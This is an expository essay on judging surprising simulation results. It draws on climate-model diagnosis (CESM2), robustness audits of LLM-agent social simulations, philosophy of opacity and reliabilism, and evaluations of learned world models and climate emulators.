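Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should survive more changes to the simulation, and they call such tests robustness audits. A researcher who only wants to suggest a possible pattern should at least show that it does not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one language model. A causal claim, such as that friendships between like-minded people drive polarization, also needs tests of the personas, the agents' memory, the rules for interacting and the outcome measure. Policy advice needs the most testing, because readers may take a simulated effect as a prediction about real people. The team would also require more testing when agents have more freedom or when a mistake could do serious harm.

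Some changes in the outcome don't count against a claim. In another of the team's simulations, 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed the regulation of AI on a social network. When the starting network connected slightly more agents who already agreed, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Real discussions may well depend on who knows whom, so researchers can use this result to see where the claim applies. The format of a persona, however, has no counterpart in the society being modeled, so a conclusion that changes with the format is about the program. The team asks researchers to decide before seeing any results which changes belong to each kind and how much the outcome may vary.

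Because nobody can test every choice in a model, Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their particular claim and report which ones they left untested. This is practical advice, but it requires modellers to guess which choices matter. An audit of the tag model that varied the cost of helping from 0.05 to 0.3 would have found nothing wrong. The result disappeared only when somebody thought of changing "less than or equal to" to "less than".

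A single audit also may not settle which details matter, because a later one can give different answers. In May, the team found that GPT-5.2's social network became more divided when agents saw ten posts instead of five, and that how often agents were active made no significant difference. In October, the level of activity had a significant effect, but the number of posts did not. The May paper made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, which may explain part of the change.

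A result that survives every such test may still be wrong about people. Ye and colleagues say that robustness is only one part of validity, and that researchers must check separately whether simulated agents behave as humans do. For example, language models from different companies could all cooperate in every version of a game that people play differently. Some of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review compared agents with human players in trust games and in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses.

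## How can one tell an artefact from a discovery, and must it be explained first?

Climate scientists, chemists and modellers of societies investigated surprising results in much the same way. They changed something and checked whether the result persisted, or they looked for it in the real system. Seven tests cover most of what they did. No single test can tell all four readings of a surprise apart, so an investigator has to know which readings each test can rule out.

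### Seven tests

| Test | What a pass makes less likely | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use shorter time steps or a finer grid | An artefact of the step or grid size | The rules themselves |
| Check conservation laws and other exact results | An implementation error that breaks one of them | Errors and artefacts that break none of them |
| Write the program again from its description | A coding error in the original | Any assumption in the description |
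| Swap one component at a time | That component as the sole cause | Several components acting together |
| Change choices that seemed harmless | An artefact of those choices | Choices that nobody thought of changing |
| Compare the model with data from outside its tuning range | Errors that cancel only under the tuned conditions, and model-only behaviour | Errors that also cancel under the new conditions |
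| Look for the surprise in new measurements of the target | Model-only behaviour | The model's way of producing the result |

A surprise passes a test if it is still there after the change or, in the last two rows, if the data agree with the model. Only those two rows involve the target, so a surprise can pass every other test and still be model-only behaviour.

Shortening the time step tells a modeller more if they do it twice. In many numerical methods the error shrinks in proportion to $h^p$, where $h$ is the length of the step and $p$ is a known whole number. If $Q(h)$ is the result with step $h$, then

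$$\frac{Q(h)-Q(h/2)}{Q(h/2)-Q(h/4)} \approx 2^p$$

Suppose $p$ is 2 and three runs give 10.0, 9.0 and 8.75. The differences are 1.0 and 0.25, so their ratio is 4, as it should be, and the results would approach about 8.67 as the steps get shorter. If the surprise is still there at 8.67, the step size did not cause it. A ratio far from 4 would suggest a mistake in the code, even if the results appeared to be settling down. In a chaotic model, where tiny differences grow quickly, the modeller has to compare long-run averages instead of single values.

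Exact laws and rewritten programs are best at catching mistakes in code. Equipartition exposed the flaw in the Berkeley water program without anyone having to know how many liquids the model had. A rewritten program is less useful if it inherits something from the original. For example, both new versions of the tag model kept the misleading "or equal to" from the published description.

Swapping components works best if nothing else changes. In 1978 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling": make no more than one change at a time when tracing cause and effect. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that comparisons between laboratories do not follow this law, because the laboratories' models differ in many ways at once. Even within one model, a swap can mislead. If either of two faults is enough to cause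 a surprise, removing one leaves the surprise in place, so the removed part seems not to be at fault. If the surprise needs both faults, removing either one makes it vanish, even though neither causes it alone.

A surprising result may be real even if it disappears when part of the model is deleted. Wissel's model of a beech forest stops producing patches if the modeller deletes the rule about sunlight, but sudden sun does kill old beeches. The investigator also has to check whether the deleted part represents something in the target system. If it does, that part is a possible cause of the result. If it doesn't, as with the shape of a grid cell, the result was probably an artefact.

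Once investigators suspect a cause, they can work out what else it would explain. O'Loughlin describes how Gleckler and colleagues did this in 1995 with 15 models of the atmosphere. They calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance each model's energy budget, and in some models the heat went north through much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the simulated clouds, so they replaced the clouds' effect on radiation with observed values and repeated the calculation. The heat then went in the right direction. This was good evidence that the simulated clouds were at fault, but the team did not examine how each model simulated them and so could not tell its developers which rule to change.

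### Combining the tests

One test seldom settles the matter, so an investigator needs a way to combine several. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, describes one common view of evidence, on which a fact is a good indication of a hypothesis if it is likely when the hypothesis is true and unlikely when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule for updating the odds that a surprise is real:

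$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In this example with invented numbers, a climate model produces a sudden shift in rainfall. Before any tests, its builders think the odds are 1 to 4 that the real climate could do the same, a probability of 20%. They then get three results.

- Another group's model produces the same shift. The builders judge this three times as likely if the shift is real, so the likelihood ratio is 3.
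- The shift survives changes to the grid and to several other choices that seemed harmless. The ratio is 2.
- The model reproduces rainfall records from a period that nobody used in tuning it. The ratio is 4.

The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = \frac{24}{4} = \frac{6}{1}$$

which is a probability of 6/7, or 86%.

Now suppose that the other group had borrowed the first group's cloud scheme and that the scheme causes the shift. Both models would produce it whether or not it was real, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then

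$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 2 \times 4 = \frac{2}{1}$$

or 67%. The chance that the shift is not real has more than doubled, from 14% to 33%, although every test gave the same result as before.

An investigator can safely multiply the likelihood ratios from several tests only if each ratio is judged given the earlier results. Ten changes of grid size are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a surprising result that persists through nine of them will probably persist through the tenth whether or not it is real.

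The same arithmetic shows the limit of testing the program alone. Suppose the 4 in the odds of 1 to 4 consists of 1 for an implementation error, 1 for an artefact and 2 for model-only behaviour. Perfect tests of the code and the modelling choices would rule out the first two, leaving odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%, which no further test of that kind can raise. A new measurement that would find the behaviour 90% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it belonged only to the model, has a likelihood ratio of 9. Finding the behaviour would then raise the odds to 9 to 2, or 82%. These figures are also invented, but the limit is general. Someone who has checked a program thoroughly can be sure of what the model implies and still have good reason to doubt that the world behaves that way.

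### When models agree because they are related

Climate scientists usually base their projections on many models, together called an ensemble. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) explain in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* that a single model may contain several million lines of code and still only approximate the climate. When the models agree, scientists tend to trust the result more. Pirtle (2010) warns that scientists commonly treat the models as independent of one another, although there are many reasons to think they are not.

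The mistake can be large. Suppose the odds are again 1 to 4, and five models show the same surprise, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the models are independent, the combined ratio is $3^5 = 243$ and the probability is 98%. If the surprise comes from a piece of code that all five share, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is 43%.

Nobody designed the usual ensembles to avoid this problem. The first large coordinated comparison of atmospheric models began in 1989 and included 31 groups, nearly everyone in the field, with each group contributing the model it already had. Climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity", and it does not systematically sample the possible ways of building a model.

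Models can also share data. If every group adjusts its model to match the same record of past warming, the models' agreement about past warming is no evidence that any of them is right. An error in the record would affect them all.

A family tree of models does not show how much their shared components affect the results. O'Loughlin describes a 1997 comparison by Sengupta and Boyle of four models that all started from the same code. Three of them also used the same scheme for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, but those three did not group together in their errors. Differences in how the models handled land and radiation apparently mattered more. Two models that share an ocean component may therefore give nearly independent evidence about unexpected cloud behaviour. One can test this by replacing the shared component in one of them and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

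Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, draw on Weisberg for a similar recommendation. Researchers should look for a result that recurs in models with different structures, not just different starting conditions or values for a few parameters. They should then look for what the models share that produces the result. This second step is easy to skip, but it distinguishes a shared physical principle from a shared shortcut.

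### Can anyone trace a fault in a very large model?

An investigator can become fairly confident about whether a model's unexpected behaviour is an artefact or a discovery without knowing why it occurs. Philosophers disagree about whether this should worry anyone and about how much anyone could find out.

Most simulations are what Humphreys calls "essentially opaque" to people. A program with 100 independent either-or choices has $2^{100}$ possible paths, or about $10^{30}$, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Humphreys thinks that computers have become superior authorities in a growning number of sciences, and that people now have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their abilities.

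Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, replies that this blames the human mind for a problem caused by bad programming. Software engineers divide a large program into components with clear boundaries and check those, rather than every path through the whole program. If the 100 choices fall into ten separate components with ten choices each, testing every path through every component takes only $10 \times 2^{10}$, or 10,240, tests.

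Programmers who skip this work to get a program running build up what engineers call technical debt, which leads to errors and maintenance later. Newman cites a study of one large, long-lived software system. It found that defects spanning several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next.

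But this saves effort only if the components stay separate, and in a climate model they may not. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that nobody can work out how much each part of such a model contributes to its successes and failures. They call this problem confirmation holism, because the model has to be accepted or rejected as a whole. O'Loughlin describes the three reasons they gave.

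1. The parts exchange results at every time step, so the output comes from their interaction. Modellers also design each new part to work with the parts already there. Lenhard and Winsberg call this fuzzy modularity.
2. Models contain kludges, which are untidy fixes that work for reasons nobody fully understands.
3. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which then become hard to change. The philosopher William Wimsatt's term for this is generative entrenchment.

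In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) uses a parable by the economist Herbert Simon to explain what such models lack. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and whenever the telephone rings, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora assembles units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a little work with each call. Engineers like to build and check large systems in Hora's way. Lenhard argues that people who build simulations cannot keep to this method because they have to tune their simulations.

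A set of rules for clouds typically contains more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most without a clear physical meaning. Modellers judge each number by how the whole model behaves while the others stay fixed, so errors come to compensate for one another. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two terms, which should be 2 and 3 but are 4 and 1. The total is still correct at 5. If a modeller corrects only the first term, the total falls to 3, and the better model looks worse. Something similar happened with CESM2, whose faulty limit on ice crystals had brought its clouds closer to satellite observations.

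Tuning is a better argument for holism than kludges are. Better programming can remove a kludge, but clouds and aerosols affect each other in the real atmosphere too, so no software design can separate their effects. Newman's figures come from a single system, and they show that tangled faults take a lot of work to fix, which both sides already believed.

### What the CESM2 diagnosis shows about holism

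O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg looked for evidence in the wrong place, because their examples of failed diagnosis come from comparisons of many models, where the models differ in dozens of ways and no one knows them all well. The difficulty may come from how scientists organise such comparisons rather than from the tangled code of any one model. Even the comparison that began in 1989 led to 26 follow-up projects, several of which found sources of error.

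Comparing even a few models can reveal the cause of an odd result. In 2014 Pitari and colleagues studied how four models responded to spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Three included chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles. The fourth left them out, and the team could attribute its different ozone result and colder polar air to that omission.

Working on a single model is easier still. NCAR's developers ran CESM2 nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the effect of the new emissions data mainly to the model's clouds. O'Loughlin expects a holist to object that nobody has shown whether the clouds were 100% or 50% responsible, and replies that no diagnosis could meet that standard.

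The runs in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* allow a more exact answer because the NCAR team made its changes both separately and together. The new cloud schemes together had added 2.7°C to the simulated ice-age cooling.

| Change to the model with all new schemes | Cooling removed (°C) |
|---|---|
| Restore the old ice formation | 3.1 |
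| Restore the old treatment of droplets and crystals | 2.7 |
| Restore all the old schemes | 2.7 |
| Remove the limit on ice crystals | 2.1 |
| Shorten the time step | 0.8 |
| Remove the limit and shorten the time step | 2.6 |

Restoring the old version of either of two components removed all the extra cooling. If each new scheme is held responsible for the cooling that disappeared when it was replaced, the two together account for 5.8°C of a 2.7°C excess, or about 215%. The extra cooling seems to have needed both new schemes at once. If so, it can't be divided into a share for each, however well one understands the model.

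Removing the limit accounts for 2.1°C and shortening the time step for 0.8°C, a total of 2.9°C, while making both changes together removed 2.6°C. The effects of these two specific faults nearly add up, so here it makes sense to say how much each contributed.

Lenhard and Winsberg's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can trace a fault in a climate model. NCAR's team did, and found a line of code and a time step at fault. But the claim is right that modellers cannot always separate how much each component contributes to an error, and that the effect of a fault can depend on how they have tuned everything else, as the later work on CESM2's clouds suggests.

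### Does a good record justify trust?

Durán and Formanek accept that people cannot survey most simulations but argue that people may trust them anyway. They treat a simulation as a long argument from assumptions to a result. Someone who knows how computer circuits work could justify every step of a program that only prints "hello world". A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to do this, so the justification has to come from outside the calculation.

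They find it in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine makes the next good cup more likely. In Durán and Formanek's version, which they call computational reliabilism, people may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and they can learn that it is reliable from four sources:

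- verification and validation;
- agreement among models with different structures;
- a history of successes and failures with similar simulations;
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source of trust on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger. They also want scientists to give reasons for trusting each source, whereas Goldman's theory lets a person benefit from a reliable process without showing that it is reliable. For example, a simulation of segregation may start by placing households at random, and its results are worthless if the random-number generator is faulty. So the modeller has to check the generator, and then perhaps whatever was used to check it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

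They also have an answer to Newman. Good software design deliberately hides details so that someone working on one component can ignore the inner workings of the others. Well-organised code is easier to repair, but the people who work on it still do not see everything it does.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that this approach leaves out half of the problem. Validation cannot remove opacity, because a simulation of an imaginary universe with different gravity can be opaque even though it has no target to be compared with. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that definition, a simulation with an excellent record may be both trustworthy and opaque.

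Surprises raise a further difficulty for reliabilism, because a good average record may be weak evidence that the unusual results are right. Suppose that a simulation gives 1,000 results, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong, and that five of the right results and five of the wrong ones surprise its builders. The simulation is right 99% of the time overall, but only half the time when its result is surprising. These numbers are invented, but wrong results will often be more surprising than right ones, since most of what experts expect is true.

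Parker defines reliability relative to a domain of application. A forecasting system may predict the next day's highest temperature at London Heathrow very well for a year but do worse across all of Europe's major airports over five years, so a good record at Heathrow justifies trusting its forecasts there, but not necessarily elsewhere. A builder who meets a surprise should likewise ask how often the simulation's surprising results have been right. For a new kind of surprise, there may be no record at all.

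### Can a simulation reveal anything new about the world?

Morgan, Parke and Currie disagreed about whether simulations can surprise people as experiments do. The underlying question is what a surprised person has learned. Parker quotes Beisbart's argument that people learn about the world from simulations only as they do from arguments, by working out what their existing knowledge implies, whereas experimenters "gather experience".

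Parker thinks the answer depends on who is learning. Someone who knows their height (1.8 metres), their weight (75.5 kilograms) and the formula for body mass index learns nothing new by calculating that theirs is 23.3, because this already followed from what they knew. But suppose that Jane, who has no training in meteorology, learns from a reliable forecasting system that tomorrow will be about 22°C. Nothing she knew before implied this, so she has gained new knowledge of the world.

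In Parker's terms, Jane received higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence exists. For example, when a pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the patient may know nothing about the tissue samples but has good reason to think that the pathologist examined them. The forecast is likewise evidence of weather measurements that Jane has never seen and could not interpret.

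Scientists can be in Jane's position with their own models. No one on the team behind a large climate model knows every measurement and rule that went into it, so a result can be new to all of them. This supports Parke's side of the argument. But Currie's narrower point still holds, because higher-order evidence is only as good as the measurements and theory behind it. If a simulation surprises its builders outside the domain where it is reliable, they learn something about the model but get only a hypothesis about the world.

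Research on supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that can produce tornadoes, shows how scientists can use such a suggestion. Hail, lightning and violent winds make it hard to put instruments inside a supercell, but a simulation gives the temperature, pressure and wind at every grid point and time step. Parker's *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate* describes how meteorologists in the 1980s studied simulated supercells almost as if they were real. They found a new explanation for why these storms tend to drift to the right of the surrounding wind, and began to doubt an existing idea about how a supercell starts to produce tornadoes.

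The meteorologists did not treat the simulated storms as proof. A 1987 review warned that some of the mechanisms still needed testing against better observations. Philosophers call an explanation at this stage "how-possibly" because it describes how something could happen. Measurements must support it before it counts as an explanation of how the thing actually happens.

Researchers are less careful when there are no measurements to wait for. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, cite the oceanographer Corinne Le Quéré, who recalls that people treated the first few published results from models of carbon in the ocean as the truth, because almost nobody had the data to check them. A later model that disagreed with those results could look like the one with the artefact.

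### Simulating without understanding

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held worried that his field was getting better at simulating the climate without understanding it any better. He compared climate science with biology. Biologists learned how human cells work partly by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice, which are simpler and share much of the same machinery. The Earth's climate has no simpler natural version, so climate scientists have to build a series of models, from very simple to very detailed, and study how the behaviour changes from one to the next.

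One such model, by Frierson and colleagues, is a rotating sphere with the same surface everywhere. Water vapour in its air releases heat when it condenses but does not affect radiation, and there are no clouds. The researchers tried three rules for convection and got three visibly different belts of tropical rain. A difference like that could have hundreds of causes in a full climate model, but this model has few enough possible causes for somebody to find the right one.

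Held gives a practical reason to want this understanding. Developers can test some parts of a climate model separately. For example, they compare the code for radiation under clear skies with far more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. If every part could be tested this way, developers could improve a model one part at a time and might hardly need to understand the whole. But they had no agreed way to represent convection, so they tried ideas and kept what worked. Held calls this tinkering, without meaning it as an insult. Understanding makes tinkering less random, because a developer who knows why a model puts rain in the wrong place knows which rule to try changing.

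Lenhard, in his part of the paper with Gramelsberger and Parker, suggests that modellers often settle for something less. By adjusting a model repeatedly, they get a feel for how it will respond, as an experienced mechanic does with an engine. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding. It is useful for tuning, but it comes from past runs, and a surprise is a case where it has failed.

Held saw a danger in putting all the effort into the largest models, which would be obsolete within decades. Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) argue in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies* that research money still goes mainly to ever more detailed models, and that funders should divide it more evenly among different kinds of model.

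### When reliability is enough

Whether someone has to explain a surprise before relying on it depends on what they want to do with it.

A familiar kind of forecast does not need to be explained if it has been reliable. If a system has accurately predicted thousands of next-day temperatures at one airport, a pilot can rely on it without knowing how it represents convection, even if its builders don't know either. Users can check each prediction the next day, so they will notice if the system starts to fail, and each mistake does little harm.

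People can also establish that a surprise is real without explaining it. D'Ancona noticed the wartime rise in predatory fish before Volterra could explain it. If the equations had come first, the same records would have been good evidence that the prediction was right. A direct measurement like this shows only whether the target behaves in a certain way.

An explanation becomes necessary when someone wants to apply a result where there are no measurements. For example, no one can check a forecast for doubled carbon dioxide against a long series of earlier doublings. A climate scientist who wants to rely on the forecast has to know which processes produce the warming and whether they would work the same way on a hotter planet. Tests against past climates can partly make up for a missing explanation, but each past climate differs from the future one.

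Anyone who wants to repair a model or intervene in its target needs an explanation too. CESM2's developers could not correct its excessive ice-age cooling until they knew about the limit and the time step. Someone who wants to prevent a real event has to know its cause, and a model can predict the event correctly for the wrong reason. Forest managers who wanted to keep a beech forest patchy would focus on sunlight if they relied on Wissel's model, but on storms if they relied on BEFORE.

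## What do surprises in a learned world model mean?

NCAR's team could find the limit on ice crystals in CESM2 because somebody had written it into the code. Nobody writes such rules into a learned model, whether for how clouds form or for what happens when a robot's gripper closes on a cup. Its developers choose a neural network, which is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and give it records of how some system changed over time. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the network's predictions come close to the records.

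Programmers can therefore verify little about a learned model. They can check that the software does its arithmetic correctly and that the training program read the right files, but they can't compare the learned numbers with a specification, because there isn't one. The idea of an implementation error is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the developer believes the program does. The developer of a learned model usually hopes the predictions will be good but has no detailed belief about what the numbers do.

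A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, often in response to an agent's actions. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions before taking them. To look more than one step ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. This process is called a rollout, and small errors can grow as it continues.

### A definition that needs no rulebook

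Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, offer a definition of a faithful world model that does not depend on anyone's intentions. The environment has a state $s_t$, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and an action $a_t$ turns it into the next state. The model receives only observations, such as camera images. Its encoder turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$, which serves as the model's summary of the state. A learned rule $\hat{f}$ then predicts the next summary. The model is faithful if, once the encoder has received enough observations,

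$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \ \Rightarrow\ s_t = s'_{t'}$$

where the primes mark a second run of the same environment. The equation on the left says that two routes must lead to the same place: letting the environment take a real step and encoding the result, or encoding first and letting the model predict the step. The condition on the right says that two different states never share a summary, so the encoding keeps the whole state. This is a stricter standard than matching a target in the conditions someone has checked, because it covers every state and action.

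Suppose the state is a single number that shrinks by 10% at each step, so $s' = 0.9s$, and the encoder doubles it to produce the summary $z = 2s$. The correct rule for the summary is $z' = 0.9z$, but training has produced $z' = 0.95z$. Starting from $s = 10$, the summaries predicted by the learned rule diverge from the encodings of the true states.

| Steps | True state, encoded | Model's prediction | Prediction divided by truth |
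|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 19 | 1.056 |
| 10 | 6.97 | 11.97 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 4.29 | 5.1 |

The model's prediction is off by 5.6% after one step, an error that a developer who tested only single steps might accept. After 30 steps, the prediction is five times too large.

The encoding in this example is fine, since halving $z$ recovers $s$. If the encoder squared the state instead, the rule $z' = 0.81z$ would predict every summary perfectly, but 3 and −3 would both become 9 and the model could no longer distinguish them. If the encoder turned every state into zero, its output would be even easier to predict, so the definition needs both conditions.

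To measure how far a model departs from the equation on the left, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replay recorded actions through it for $H$ steps and compare the predicted summary $\hat{z}_H$ with the encoding of what really happened. They call the result latent rollout consistency. For a summary with one number it is

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum (z_H - \hat{z}_H)^2}{\sum (z_H - \bar{z}_H)^2}$$

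where the sums run over many episodes and $\bar{z}_H$ is the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. If the starting states in the example are spread evenly around zero, consistency is 99.7% after one step and 49% after ten, and it falls below zero at step 13. To see whether an encoding keeps the state, the researchers train a small separate network, a probe, to recover the true positions and speeds from $z$.

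### High scores from poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model on tasks simple enough that the true physics was available: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict the reward, the score for the task. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next summary of what it observes, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. Some versions received exact positions and speeds, and others received images.

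A few of the CartPole results show how far prediction and performance can come apart.

| Model and input | Consistency after 10 steps (%) | Consistency after 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, exact state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM, exact state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true speeds | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, one image plus true speeds | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

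TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward even when its 30-step predictions were nearly worthless. LeWM predicted far better from the same kind of input but mostly failed at the task. According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment, but LeWM with the exact state comes very close to doing so on CartPole.

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor long predictions because it hardly uses them. Its planner looks three steps ahead, takes one action and plans again from a new observation. It also relies on learned estimates of how promising each situation is. When the researchers removed those estimates and planned with the learned dynamics alone, the versions given exact states still scored about 900 on the two swing-up tasks, while those given images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. LeWM has no such estimates, and swinging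 up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which its predictions stayed accurate.

The researchers also examined one large TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks. Reward and 30-step consistency were uncorrelated across those tasks (−0.11, well within chance). On most of the tasks with a walking figure, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with consistency close to zero. A developer therefore can't infer from high reward that a model predicts well. These results don't show that better predictions are useless, because they come from a single model and the tasks differ in how hard they are to predict. In a separate experiment with a perfect simulator of CartPole, adding noise to the simulator's steps lowered both consistency and reward.

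The researchers couldn't look up the cause of the poor predictions, so they ran experiments. Probes recovered positions accurately from the image-based models but speeds much less accurately, which makes sense because a single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving. Supplying the true speeds improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not those of DreamerV3. In another experiment, they scrambled the exact state with a reversible formula, so no information was lost. LeWM still solved CartPole after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. The missing speeds therefore explain only part of the problem, and the rest has to do with the difficulty of learning simple physics from awkward coordinates.

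### Climate emulators that are right for the wrong reason

A climate emulator must capture far more than a model of a pole on a cart, and nobody has the climate's true state to compare it with. Emulators run hundreds of times faster than physics-based models. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them in November. The developers had trained all eight on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, for the years 1979 to 2014. The emulators then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 from observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, with no information about carbon dioxide, ozone or aerosols. Two of them, both versions of NeuralGCM, solve written equations for the large-scale flow of air and learn the rest. The other six are entirely learned.

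The best emulators reproduced land warming about as well as physics-based models did, but the emulators as a group varied much more. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. The middle 90% of the emulator runs ranged from 0.28°C of cooling to 1.18°C of warming, compared with 0.63 to 1.06°C of warming for the physics-based runs.

Some of the agreement was suspicious. Most of the emulators correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, but the real cooling came from rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, and the emulators' inputs represented neither. The seas warmed over the same years, so the emulators probably lowered their training error by linking warm seas to a cold stratosphere. That link holds as long as the seas and the gases change together. A scientist who used an emulator to study the effect of warmer seas alone would get cooling that has no physical cause.

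The clearest case involves the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator roughly every two years. An emulator called cBottle-1-3 reproduced these winds with a correlation of 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but the correlation was −0.1 from 2015, the first year outside its training data. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, so sea temperatures do not determine it. cBottle-1-3 produces each sample independently, using the date and sea temperatures, so it cannot carry the cycle forward from one sample to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds that had accompanied each pattern of sea temperature in the training data. Its simulated land temperatures, which do depend on the sea, kept following ERA5's year-to-year changes after 2014, although they were 0.85°C too cold on average.

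Anyone who had checked cBottle-1-3 only against the years up to 2014 would have called it a faithful model of these winds. Physics-based models can also match the past for the wrong reason, as CESM2's offsetting errors showed, but their developers do not usually give them the correct winds for every month and then test them on the same months.

An emulator given the missing input may still use it wrongly. Baxter and colleagues ran ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that does receive carbon dioxide, with the gas held constant while the seas warmed as observed. Its warming over land disappeared. In physics-based models run with greenhouse gases and other outside influences fixed at pre-industrial levels, about two-thirds of the land warming remained, because warm seas heat the land. The emulator's land warming therefore depended too much on carbon dioxide and too little on sea temperature. Holding one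 input fixed is the nearest equivalent to deleting a line of code, and it revealed this error, which the emulator's good match with the record had hidden.

In two of the emulators, land temperatures jumped abruptly at a random date between 1981 and 1994, which nobody would have guessed from the record. The jumps began in the stratosphere. Checking whether the real climate did this was easy, because the runs used observed ocean conditions from years with good records. ERA5 contains no such jump, so the behaviour exists only in the models. By contrast, when the North Atlantic in a physics-based model suddenly turned cold, scientists had to search the geological past to see whether the real ocean could do that.

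### Faults an emulator inherits and faults it adds

An emulator trained on another model, which researchers call its parent, can copy a fault from the parent or add one of its own. The remedy is to improve whichever model introduced the fault.

*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) separated the two by comparing versions of the emulator ACE2 that had the same design but different parents. One version learned from ERA5, and the other learned from SHiELD, a physics-based model that makes hot land too hot. SHiELD has 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the threshold. The version trained on SHiELD reproduced this excess in a decade that its developers had left out of its training. The version trained on ERA5 had about the right number of hot days. The excess therefore came from a fault in SHiELD that the emulator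 had copied faithfully, not from the emulator's design.

By contrast, the ACE2 emulators lost some of what climate scientists call land memory, which both parents have. Damp soil cools the air for weeks after rain, while dry soil keeps heating it. Zhang measured how long a summer day's temperature over land helps to predict later ones. The correlation dropped below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, against 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. The emulators also lost about four-fifths of the link between past rain and present evaporation. Their lack of a soil moisture variable may explain the lost memory of rain, but it cannot by itself explain why the temperature correlation drops so quickly. NeuralGCM also has no soil moisture variable and lost the memory of rain to a similar degree, yet by one measure it kept nearly all of ERA5's summer temperature memory.

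For learned models, this comparison partly serves the purpose that a specification serves for written ones. It checks the emulator against something definite, the parent, but doesn't show whether the parent is right.

### Testing an emulator on a climate it has never met

Climate emulators have to work outside their training data because they are built to study a changing climate. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest checking how well they do this by training them on the cooler season and testing them on the warmer one. They tried this with up to 200 small networks that estimate rainfall, then trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better on the unfamiliar season also did better on the later climate. Leading emulators that combine physics with learned parts became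 markedly less accurate on the seasonal test.

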